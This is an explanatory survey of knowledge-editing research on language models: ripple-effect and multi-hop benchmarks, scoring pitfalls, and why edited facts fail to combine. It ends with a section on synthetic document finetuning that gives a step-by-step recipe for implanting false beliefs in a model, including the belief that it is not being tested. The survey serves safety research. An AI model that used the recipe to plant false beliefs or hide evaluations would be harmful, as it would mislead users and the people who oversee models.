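Most of these question types go back to a benchmark called RippleEdits, which Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built from the public database Wikidata. They define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of facts that the model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. The size of this set varies greatly. Moving Rome from Italy to France also changes the country of the Colosseum, while giving the musician Prince a new brother changes much less. Their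 six tests can be illustrated with the new brother:

- **Logical generalization:** Prince is now the brother's sibling too.
- **Compositionality I:** the professions of Prince's siblings now include the brother's.
- **Compositionality II:** the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include the brother.
- **Subject aliasing:** the brother is also a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson.
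- **Preservation:** Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
- **Relation specificity:** Prince's mother is still the same person.

The benchmark has 2,000 edits based on recent additions to Wikidata, plus 2,000 false edits, half about randomly chosen entities and half about popular ones. There are roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit. The questions reach at most two hops from the edit, so they don't cover looser consequences, such as a numerical estimate that relies on the new fact.

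Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. The edited models answered at least 86.8% of the alias questions correctly in every setting. They did worse on logical consequences, especially for popular entities. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model answered 53.8% of the logical questions correctly for random entities and 5.5% for popular ones. A popular entity has more related facts that need to change, which may explain the gap.

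They compared these methods with putting the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". This often worked better than changing the weights. Averaged over the three sets of edits, it scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. But on GPT-NeoX with recent facts, ROME scored 54.3% on the first kind of composition and the prompt scored 29.0%. The comparison is also a little uneven, because each method was scored only on the edits that had worked for it. Still, the prompt results show that the models could answer many of the questions when the prompt included the new fact.

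In a sample of 200 questions that LLaMA got wrong after ROME edits, it gave the original answer in only 20.5% of cases. It avoided answering in 45% and produced a different wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. When the new fact was in the prompt, it avoided answering in 71% of the failures.

### MQuAKE

RippleEdits covers many kinds of consequence, while *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on chains of two to four facts. Zhong and colleagues took the chains from Wikidata and kept only those whose individual facts GPT-J could recall. ChatGPT wrote three versions of a question about each chain. The dataset has 9,218 cases with false edits and 1,868 based on real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as a new head of government.

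In one case, the model must name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. Before the edits, the right answer is Emeryville, because the film's creator, Andrew Stanton, works for Pixar, which is based there. The edits make James Watt the creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the right answer becomes Beijing.

On a subset of 3,000 cases with false edits, GPT-J scored as follows when the researchers edited the facts for one case at a time:

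| Method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Before any edit (first row), GPT-J answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, even though it could recall every fact in these chains. A perfect edit might therefore not have brought the score near 100%, but it would hardly have lowered it to 7%.

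Edits that reflected real changes in the world gave the same pattern. After editing with ROME, GPT-J recalled every new fact but correctly answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions. Before editing, it had correctly answered 34.3% of the multi-hop questions about the old facts. When the edited model wrote out its reasoning, its score rose to 11.3%, so it could sometimes use a new fact once it had written it down.

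Zhong and colleagues also tried keeping the edits outside the weights. Their method, MeLLo, has the model split a question into smaller ones and answer each. For each answer, it looks up the most relevant edit in a list and has the model correct the answer if the two conflict. With GPT-J, MeLLo scored 38.9% on the false edits and 85.9% on the real changes when the list held the edits for one case. When the list held the edits for all 3,000 false cases, the score on false edits fell to 14.2%, partly because the method has to find the right edits in a much longer list.

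### Recent scores

Newer editing methods still have this problem. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used five methods to edit single facts from RippleEdits in GPT-J. For each edit, they compiled one set of related facts that should change and another that should not. On average, 62.5% of the first set changed to the right new answer, and 64.7% of the second set went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing knowledge, had the highest error rate on the second set, at 71.2%.

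In newer models, too, an edit often fails to change what follows from it. Park and Jo used MEMIT to make 100 separate edits to facts about popular entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 of the edits succeeded, but the model then answered only 6% of the logical questions and 39% of the first kind of compositional question correctly. In 41% of the tests, the model retained facts about the same entity that should not have changed.

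*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* tested three models, each on 213 questions in which an unedited fact follows the edited one, as in the question about Ada's city. Models edited by fine-tuning answered about 30% correctly. So did models edited with CaKE, a method that Zhao and colleagues describe as adding multi-hop examples to the edit to improve this kind of recall.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because each study chose its own consequences and its own rules for counting them. Huang and colleagues also gave every method the related facts as additional edits in their main comparison. If someone edits both Ada's employer and the city where she works, a correct answer of "Porto" no longer shows that the model inferred the city from the employer.

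### Scoring traps

Suppose, in another invented example, that a tester makes 100 edits and asks one two-hop question about each. Before editing, the model could complete 60 of the 100 chains with its original facts. After editing, it completes 15 of those 60 with the new facts. The score, which *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* calls composition retention, is 15/60, or 25%. Dividing by 100 would give 15%, but it would count the 40 chains that the model couldn't complete before editing as failures of the edits.

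Cohen and colleagues apply a similar filter, but they also leave out edits that didn't take hold. This is reasonable for asking what happens after a successful edit, but misleading for comparing methods, because each method is then scored on a different set of edits. Park and Jo ran into this problem with two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. They tested MEMIT with and without their correction for answers of more than one token:

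| Model and method | Edits that took hold | Logical questions right, among those edits |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, MEMIT | 18% | 33% |
| LLaDA, corrected | 58% | 14% |
| Dream, MEMIT | 20% | 50% |
| Dream, corrected | 70% | 22% |

The correction made many more edits succeed, and the additional ones were generally harder, so the lower scores in the last column don't show that it does harm. The logical scores were identical on the edits that worked both with and without the correction, though there were only eight or nine of these per model. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough score over all requested edits, which the correction raises slightly, from 6% to 8% for LLaDA and from 10% to 15% for Dream.

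Most of the failed edits involved long names. The new answers in this part of RippleEdits usually span several tokens. In a separate test, the share of successful edits fell from 92% for one-token answers to 27% for four-token ones in LLaDA, and from 97% to 34% in Dream. The model often produced part of the answer, such as "dance" instead of "trance". A tester who uses only new employers with one-token names could therefore miss the problem. It is safest to report how many edits succeeded, the score among those edits, and the score with every failed edit counted as a failure.

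Scores also depend on what counts as a correct answer. MQuAKE counts a case as correct if the model correctly answers at least one of its three versions of the question. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) therefore also reports accuracy per question. A model that got exactly one version right in every case would score 100% per case and 33% per question.

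A model can also reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. If it thinks Ada works for some other firm in Porto, it will still name the right city. *PokeMQA* (2023) guards against this by requiring the model to write out its steps and accepting an answer only if every step is also right. He et al. instead ask about the edited fact, the unedited fact and the full chain separately. For Ada, this would show whether the model had failed to learn her new employer, forgotten where Marevo is, or kept both facts but failed to combine them.

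Finally, the answer key may be wrong. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 of the 3,000 answers in the usual MQuAKE subset were incorrect when a method had access to all the edits at once, because an edit from one case changed the correct answer to another case. Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in September 2024, so scores from before and after that date may not be comparable.

### What a bare edit leaves open

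All these tests depend on knowing what should follow from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is often unknown. Editing raises the same problem as how a rational person should revise beliefs given new information, which philosophers have worked on for decades without finding a complete answer.

Testing is difficult when a new fact could be true in several ways. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else. The edit doesn't determine which, so there is no agreed probability that the model should now give to Obama being American.

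The right conclusion also depends on what the believer already thinks. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so seeing a green apple is some evidence that all ravens are black. How much evidence depends on how many unseen objects there are. If every raven so far was black and the apple is the last unseen object in the world, seeing it proves that all ravens are black, but if billions of objects remain unseen, it is almost no evidence. Two rational believers can therefore see the same apple and draw different conclusions. A tester would need to know a model's background beliefs to judge whether it has responded sensibly to an edit, and tests of editing had not taken these beliefs into account.

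An edit also comes without a source or context. The instruction to replace Soliane with Marevo doesn't specify whether Ada changed jobs or the old record was a mistake. The model should still answer that she used to work in Lyon if she changed jobs, but not if the record was wrong.

Some philosophers would say that the right response to uncertain consequences is a probability, and Hase and colleagues built a test on this basis. They generated sentences about an artificial world based on Wikidata, in which some facts make others more likely. Where someone studied, for instance, affects what their occupation probably is. They trained a small transformer with 83 million parameters on these sentences. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, which counts how often each fact occurs and treats an edit as new evidence of a stated strength. It calculates the probability of a dependent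 fact by adding up the possibilities:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

The sum runs over every school the person might have attended. The same calculation answers the open question about Ada's home. Suppose the evidence makes it 95% likely that she works for Marevo and 5% likely that she is still at Soliane. If 80% of Marevo's staff live in Porto and none of Soliane's do, the probability that she lives in Porto is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.76. These numbers are invented, but a tester needs an expected answer of this kind to score such a question. Here, the model should lean towards Porto without being certain.

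Hase and colleagues edited the transformer with a small fine-tuning update. In cases where the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model's answers agreed with the Bayesian model's as follows:

| Question about | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| A dependent fact about the same entity | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another entity | 91% | 90% |
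| The dependent relation for another entity | 98% | 98% |

One experiment edited a model's belief about the university of a writer named Grace Stone Coates. In the artificial world used for the test, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that inference. It didn't even accept the new fact when the sentence stating it ended with "is true".

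The model was tiny. Hase and colleagues note that it lacked some basic logical abilities and that a larger one might do better. They also used only one editing method and one of many possible Bayesian models. But the vagueness of real-world consequences can't explain the 1%, because the right answer in this test was known exactly and the training data contained the dependencies needed to reach it.

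### How far this excuses poor scores

Under this argument, some apparent failures are excusable. Cohen and colleagues introduce ripple effects with an edit to the footballer Lionel Messi's team, and include his country of residence among the facts it modifies. Players who change teams often move, but they don't have to. Similarly, a model that still has Ada living in Lyon may be wrong, but the edit alone doesn't show that it is. "I don't know" would be a good answer here, although Cohen and colleagues count such replies as failures.

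Some false edits are also so strange that a sensible person would look for another explanation. Most people who were told that James Watt created *WALL-E* would assume this was a different James Watt, since the engineer died in 1819. They would then have no reason to think his employer was in Glasgow, let alone Beijing.

Uncertainty about an edit's consequences doesn't excuse wrong answers to questions with settled answers. If Ada works for Marevo and everyone at Marevo works in Porto, then Ada works in Porto, whatever else the model believes. An alias refers to the same person, and her birthplace doesn't depend on her employer. Most of the real changes in MQuAKE have settled consequences like these, yet GPT-J got only 0.3% of them right after being edited with ROME. Uncertainty also can't explain why many models did better on RippleEdits when the same kind of fact was in the prompt. For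 these questions, the errors come mainly from how the edit changed the model.

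## Why edits fail to carry through a chain of inference, and what repairs help

Suppose an edited model now answers "Marevo" when asked where Ada Keller works, and a user asks which city she works in. If the model answers immediately, it has to get from Ada to Marevo, and from Marevo to its city, Porto, in a single pass through its layers, without the name "Marevo" ever appearing in the text. Researchers call Marevo the bridge entity because it is the result of the first lookup, or hop, and the starting point of the second. Models often fail at two-hop questions like this even when they can state each fact separately, and they fail more often when one of the facts comes from an edit.

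### The path of a two-hop question

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced bridge entities through six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote 82,020 prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. A model might produce the answer without first identifying Lennon, so for each model they dropped any prompt that it could still complete correctly without the song's title or without the words "the performer of".

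Inserting a vector into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to name and describe an entity shows which entity the vector encodes. If the model then names John Lennon, the vector encodes him. The vector at the token "Imagine" encoded the bridge entity, here Lennon, in 41 to 78% of cases, usually from an early layer on. Attention then carried information about the bridge entity to the end of the prompt, mostly in the middle layers, and the answer appeared there later. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 of 32 on average, and the answer, here Yoko Ono, between layers 13 and 14.

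Earlier layers can't use what later layers produce, so if a model identifies Lennon, the bridge entity, only after the layers that could retrieve his wife's name, the second hop fails. In Llama 3 8B, when the model knew both facts but failed to combine them, the bridge entity appeared later than in successes, at layer 12 on average. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

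A stronger test is back-patching. Biran and colleagues took a prompt the model had answered incorrectly, saved a vector from a later layer, and ran the prompt again with that vector inserted at an earlier layer, at the same token. This lets the vector pass through some of the layers a second time. For 32 to 66% of the failed prompts, depending on the model and token, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. So the model often had the knowledge it needed but too few layers left to use it. Back-patching is a diagnostic tool rather than a repair, because there are hundreds of pairs to try and nobody knows in advance which will work.

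### Why an edit can be missing where the second hop needs it

ROME writes a fact into one layer, at the last token of the entity's name. He et al. tested how this affects GPT-J's answers to two-hop questions. When the edited fact came first in the chain, the model answered 28.3% of the questions correctly after an edit at layer 5 and 3.3% after one at layer 20. When it came last, the later layer did better, with 10.0% correct at layer 20 and 3.9% at layer 5. An editor can't choose the right layer in advance because the same fact can play either role.

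When the edited fact comes last, an edit at any layer can also fail because the question may not name the edited entity. For example, a question about the employer of whoever wrote a certain book on canal locks contains no "Ada Keller" token at which the edit could take effect. AlphaEdit has the same weakness because it also ties an edit to the entity's name. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* reports that three edited models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 46 to 53% of questions correctly when an unedited fact followed the edited one, but only 2 to 12% when the model had to infer the edited entity.

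Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness. After fine-tuning, the same three models answered 81 to 89% of questions correctly when the edited fact came last, and about 30% when it came first. The mix of questions in a multi-hop test can therefore determine which kind of method scores higher. In one set of 300 two-hop questions from MQuAKE, the edited fact came last in 241.

### When a fine-tuned fact reaches its implications

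*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) explains both patterns by where training stores a fact. Feng et al. fine-tuned the model OLMo-7b on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and tested whether it could infer that people in his city speak Japanese. In their account, three groups of components must work together. Informative components store the new fact in their changed weights, upstream components turn the question into a query that retrieves it, and downstream components infer the language, Japanese, from the city, Tokyo.

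To find the informative components, the researchers measure how much the right answer gains when a single component C gets its fine-tuned weights and the rest of the model keeps its original ones:

I_C = R(with the new weights in C) − R(with the original weights)

Here R is a score for the right answer, such as its log-probability. For facts used in the first hop, the important changes were mostly in early and middle MLPs at the person's name. For facts used in the second hop, they were in late-layer attention heads and MLPs at the end of the prompt.

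Next, they froze some of the layers during fine-tuning. The table gives the average rank of the right answer to the two-hop question among the possible answers, where 0 is the top:

| Layers frozen | New fact in the first hop | New fact in the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All 32 | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model ranked the new fact itself first every time unless all the layers were frozen. Asking about a fact directly therefore can't show whether it is in the right layers for a given inference. Feng and colleagues conclude that an edit should change every layer. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also finds two routes to a fine-tuned fact, one at the entity's tokens and one at the last token before the answer, and the model sometimes needs both rather than just either one.

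Fine-tuning on John Doe's city doesn't teach a model how to get from a city to its language, so it must have learned this earlier. Feng and colleagues suggest that it learns this in pretraining, when it reads an implication of a fact it already knows. Learning to extract the stored fact then helps it predict the text.

If this is right, the order of the training data should matter. The researchers tested this with the made-up relations "dax" and "wug". They assigned an animal to each city, such as the tiger to Tokyo, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They then taught the model new "dax" facts about other people. Models that had seen the facts before their implications, or mixed with them, inferred the new "wug" statements far better than models that had seen all the implications first, although all of them had learned the training statements equally well.

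In a further test, the researchers isolated the weight change from training on the implications and added it to a copy of the model that had learned different facts about the same people. The average rank of the conclusions that followed from those different facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control that used weights trained on the implications alone, the average rank was 8.38. The weight change therefore included a general way to get from a city to its animal. It also included some memorised answers, since the conclusions from the original facts improved too, though less.

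If this account is right, an edit should carry over best to the kinds of conclusion that were often drawn from such facts in the model's training data. The evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and learning rates chosen because they worked, and the tests required the model only to rank an answer first in a short list, which is easier than writing it. Some facts may also be more usable than others before any fine-tuning. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found that a model's ability to draw new inferences from a fact depended less on whether it could recall the fact than on whether a linear formula could read the fact from its activations before fine-tuning.

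### The two-hop curse

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested models on pairs of new facts and required them to write the answer. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented characters, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The two facts in a pair were always in separate training documents. For 450 of the 693 pairs, the training data also included answers to the two-hop question, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. On the remaining 243, the models recalled the individual facts and did well when they reasoned in writing. Their accuracy without written reasoning was no better than chance, a failure the researchers called the two-hop curse.

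Hopping too late can't explain this. If training had spread the facts randomly over the layers, about half the pairs would have been in the right order, so accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, but this didn't help.

The models did better when one of the facts was real. For instance, after learning that Scala is the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out the intermediate steps, compared with about 65% when asked about the real entity by name. Most edits are similar, because they link someone to an entity already in the model's training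 data.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem is how the model represents the bridge entity. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches it to produce the word "Hay", while the second hop needs a representation like the one the model has after reading about Hay. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly concludes that, on two-hop questions unlike those in training, the lower layers represent the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers have mostly learned to turn it into an output.

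*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* tested this idea on edits. Suppose a model is fine-tuned to believe that a person is a citizen of Japan. For the second hop to work, the vector at the end of "the country of citizenship of [name]" should resemble the vector the model computes for "Japan" in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B at layer 24 of 28, this vector was closer to the new entity's vector than to the old one's in 23% of questions before the edit and only 38% after it. Patching in the right vector raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%, because the second hop still worked and had been getting the wrong input.

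### Facts that work in only one direction

Asking who works for Marevo is harder for a different reason, which is that a model trained on a fact in one order often can't recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 wordings. Asked who composed the work, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. Asked who Uriah Hawthorne was, it gave the right description 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, the model never produced the name from the description, and gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders didn't help.

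The same thing may happen with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its training data stated the facts in each order, and the model may sometimes have declined to answer for privacy reasons. Llama-1 models, which weren't trained to decline such questions, showed a similar gap.

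A model can easily reverse a fact in its prompt, so the problem is in how training stores facts, and different training can reduce it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names left unreversed. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one test of reversed facts for GLM, a model trained to fill in missing passages, and 0% for Llama. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

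### Edits that depend on the wording or crowd out the answer

An edit can also depend too closely on the wording of the prompt used to make it. ROME uses a key, the vector that enters the edited matrix, to identify an entity. He et al. compared the keys for the original and reworded versions of 500 prompts. The average similarity between the original and reworded keys fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25, which helps explain why edits at late layers often fail on new wordings. The same problem can affect two-hop questions, since they always word the prompt differently.

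Other edits come up where they aren't wanted. Asked for the city where Ada works, an edited model may answer "Marevo". In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-J got 85 questions right after edits at layer 5, and would have got 121 right if it couldn't give the bridge entity as its answer. The edited answer had therefore displaced the right one in 30% of the cases the model could otherwise have solved. For the unedited model, the figure was 3%. The original answer for the edited fact also remained among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases, which fits the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that edits outweigh old facts without removing them.

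### Copying an edit into several layers

He and colleagues propose a simple repair called Redundant Editing. They compute a separate ROME edit for each of several layers and load them all into the model, so that a copy of the fact is available at different depths. These are their results for GPT-J:

| Layers edited | Two-hop, edited fact first | Two-hop, edited fact last | Average | Specificity |
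|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 76.3% |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9% | 12.5% | 20.2% | 50.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 17.0% |

With six layers, average accuracy rose by 15.5 points, a relative gain of 96%. All of the gain came from questions in which the edited fact comes last, where the edited answer is the correct one. Specificity was 17%, meaning that the model ranked the edited answer above the true one for 83% of prompts about similar entities. At least part of the apparent improvement in reasoning may therefore come from the model giving the edited answer to almost any prompt. Its text also became much more repetitive.

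### Editing the circuit

Zhao and colleagues change only the parts of the model used in the chain of inference, which they call its circuit. To find the circuit, they run the model on a two-hop prompt and on a second version about a different person, for example replacing the football coach Fernando Santos with Lionel Messi. They estimate how much each connection between components affects the answer from how much its signal differs between the two prompts and how sensitive the output is to that signal. They then select the 4,000 to 10,000 connections with the largest estimated effects and train small additions to the weight matrices involved, a technique called LoRA.

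| Model | Method | Direct questions | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LoRA on the full model | 52.9% | 25.6% |
| | ROME | 61.5% | 12.5% |
| | CaKE | 76.7% | 40.5% |
| | Circuit-based editing | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J | LoRA on the full model | 47.6% | 9.8% |
| | ROME | 52.5% | 23.2% |
| | CaKE | 85.3% | 56.3% |
| | Circuit-based editing | 85.2% | 59.3% |

The advantage over CaKE, which adds practice questions to the training data, shrinks from 8.5 points on GPT-2 XL to about 3 on GPT-J. The search for the circuit also starts from a particular chain of facts, so an editor needs to know which inference to repair. These questions come from MQuAKE, where many answers are edited facts. According to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, CaKE's gains over ordinary fine-tuning come entirely from questions whose answer was already in its training text.

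### Writing the bridge entity in a usable form

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* proposes a repair, LEGIBLE, that aims directly at the bridge entity. It adds two terms to the usual training loss:

L = L_text + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the vector at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name, and e is the vector that the original model computes for "Japan" in "This is about Japan". Training pulls h towards e. L_keep holds the vectors for the same description of three other people in place, so that the model doesn't start treating them as Japanese too. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

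On questions where an unedited fact follows the edited one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71% with this method and 30% with ordinary fine-tuning. The original model scored 54% on the same chains with its original facts. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 78% with the method, 38% with fine-tuning and 61% with its original facts. On the test by Balesni and colleagues that combines invented people with real entities, Llama 3 8B scored 49% with the method and 17% with fine-tuning.

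The improvement came with a loss of related knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B retained only 66% of its previous facts about the same relation for other entities, though this was better than the 42% it retained after fine-tuning. Most of the tests also used a separate LoRA for each edit, so they don't show what would happen if a model accumulated thousands of such edits.

### Editing the neighbouring facts together

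Huang and colleagues don't rely on the model to make the inference. For each edit, they use logical rules to generate related facts that should change, collect others that should stay the same, and plan all the changes together. For Ada, the first group would include the city where she works and the second her place of birth. Each fact i that should change has a key kᵢ and needs a new value vᵢ. The method, joint neighbourhood optimisation, chooses the values that minimise

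Σ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term makes each new answer oᵢ probable. The second limits the size of each change, especially when dᵢ is high, meaning that the key points in nearly the same direction as the key of a fact to preserve. The third gives similar values to facts with similar keys, because one matrix can't easily map nearly identical inputs to very different outputs. If the planned values still don't produce the right answers, the method doesn't make the edit.

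Huang and colleagues report improvements of at least 7.0% on RippleEdits, both in spreading changes and in preserving other facts, using models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The approach can only cover consequences that a person or a rule lists in advance.

All these repairs were developed on models far smaller than today's leading ones, and GPT-2 XL dates from 2019. Size alone seems to help only a little, at least between 7 and 14 billion parameters, where the score for fine-tuned facts rose from 30% to 38%. Balesni and colleagues also found signs that, on real two-hop questions, the gap between answers given with and without written reasoning narrows in larger models, but the larger models may have memorised more of the answers.

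### What changes when the model reasons in writing

Once a model has written "Ada works for Marevo", it processes the name Marevo from the first layer on, so the second hop has the full depth of the network and starts from an entity in its usual form. An edit tied to Marevo's name can also take effect, because the name is now in the text. This is why the models that Balesni and colleagues tested could combine new facts when they wrote out the intermediate steps but not when they answered directly.

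When Zhong and colleagues let GPT-J write out its reasoning after ROME edits, it did better on MQuAKE but still got most of the questions wrong. GPT-J is a poor reasoner by current standards, so some of these failures probably have little to do with the edits.

Putting the edit in the prompt removes the need to retrieve it from the weights. *Reason-KE++* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives Qwen2.5-7B the new facts along with the question and trains it to identify the relevant fact, split the question into smaller ones, and answer them in order. Training starts with 718 worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards correct intermediate steps as well as the final answer. The model answered 95.5% of MQuAKE questions correctly on average, compared with 8.8% for the same model edited with ROME. Accuracy was lowest, at 88.0%, on chains of four facts with the largest number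 of irrelevant facts added to the prompt. However, ROME has to store the new facts in the weights, while the prompted model was always given the facts it needed. A real system with thousands of corrections would have to find the right ones first.

Irrelevant facts are a bigger problem when the model answers without writing out its reasoning. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting premises. A small transformer they trained on the task also guessed for a long time, then abruptly learned to ignore the distracting premises and reached 100% accuracy.

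A correct final answer doesn't show that the written steps were right. When Wu and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, accuracy reached 94.7%, almost as high as with the full method. But the model split the question into the right number of steps only 19% of the time, compared with 95% for the full method. They describe this as a collapse in reasoning, but the figure was already 21% before reinforcement learning, so rewarding only the answer mostly failed to fix an existing problem.

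Wu and colleagues also give an example of an error that persists when the model writes out its steps. In the prompt, NASA makes the Volkswagen Caddy, and the question is where the manufacturer has its headquarters. An earlier version of their model correctly wrote down NASA but then placed its headquarters in Houston instead of Washington. The model had applied the edit correctly and got an unedited fact wrong, although Wu and colleagues present the error as old knowledge overriding the edit.

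A tester can separate these cases by asking the same question with and without written reasoning and checking each step. If the model writes that Ada works for Marevo in Porto but answers "Lyon" when it must answer immediately, it has both facts but fails to combine them without writing them out. If it writes that she works for Soliane, the edit didn't take effect in that wording, and further reasoning will start from the wrong firm. If it writes "Marevo" and then the wrong city, the mistake is in the unedited fact, as with NASA. If the question is who works for Marevo, written reasoning helps only if something else leads the model to generate Ada's name, since it can't retrieve her employer before then.

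## Implanting a belief by training on synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) implants a belief by training the model on thousands of generated documents, all written as if the belief were true. An edit that changes Ada Keller's employer to Marevo supplies only one new sentence, whereas SDF documents also spell out what follows from it. Safety researchers use SDF to give a model a false belief, for example that nobody is testing it, and observe what it does. Most tests of SDF therefore implant falsehoods, which helps because the model can't have learned them beforehand.

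### The recipe

Slocum and colleagues implant a belief in five steps. One example is the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

1. **Describe a world.** The editor writes several paragraphs about a world in which the fact holds, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. Slocum and colleagues call this a universe context. In the one about cakes, professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
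2. **Generate documents.** A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then comes up with ideas for each type and writes the documents.
3. **Revise them.** The language model criticises each document and rewrites it once.
4. **Add a tag and ordinary text.** The editor puts the same short tag at the start of every generated document and mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
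5. **Finetune.** The model learns to predict the text of 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 web pages, as in pretraining. The training skips the tag itself, so the model never learns to write it.

A document averages about 500 tokens. Generating all 40,000 cost about $80 per fact with Claude Haiku 3.5.

Without the fourth step, models bring up the new fact where it doesn't belong. In one example, a model trained on a false account of the drug Relyvrio mentions the drug to a user who asked about careers in healthcare policy. The tag helps because the model learns to bring up the topic when it sees the tag, which never appears in ordinary use.

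### What a full account settles

The one-line edit about Ada's employer left open where she lives and whether the old record had been a mistake. A universe context can state that she left Soliane in March, moved to Porto, and still writes to her old colleague Bruno in Lyon. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a false law of gravity, under which the force falls with the cube of the distance. The editor has to decide whether the length of the year changes under this law or something keeps it the same, and write down the answer.

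This makes the tests harder to interpret. If some of the documents describe Ada's commute across Porto, a model that names the right city may be recalling what it read rather than inferring the city from her employer. To test inference, a tester has to keep some consequences of the belief out of the documents. But some of the effects Slocum and colleagues saw seem too remote to come straight from the training text. For instance, models with a false belief about gravity changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

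The variety of the documents matters most for such consequences. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. More variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on tests of indirect consequences. Documents also worked better when they stated the fact plainly and agreed with the universe context. Realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the claims came from famous institutions, invented ones or no named source.

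Models learned most facts even from documents that opened with a warning that they were synthetic and false. The warning weakened only the least plausible beliefs. But when the researchers trained a model on chats with an instruction to pretend a fact was true, the model did not believe the fact once the instruction was removed. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role and did not affect its ordinary answers.

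### Comparing three ways to implant a fact

For their main comparison, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They sorted the facts by how hard they expected them to be to implant:

| Kind of fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
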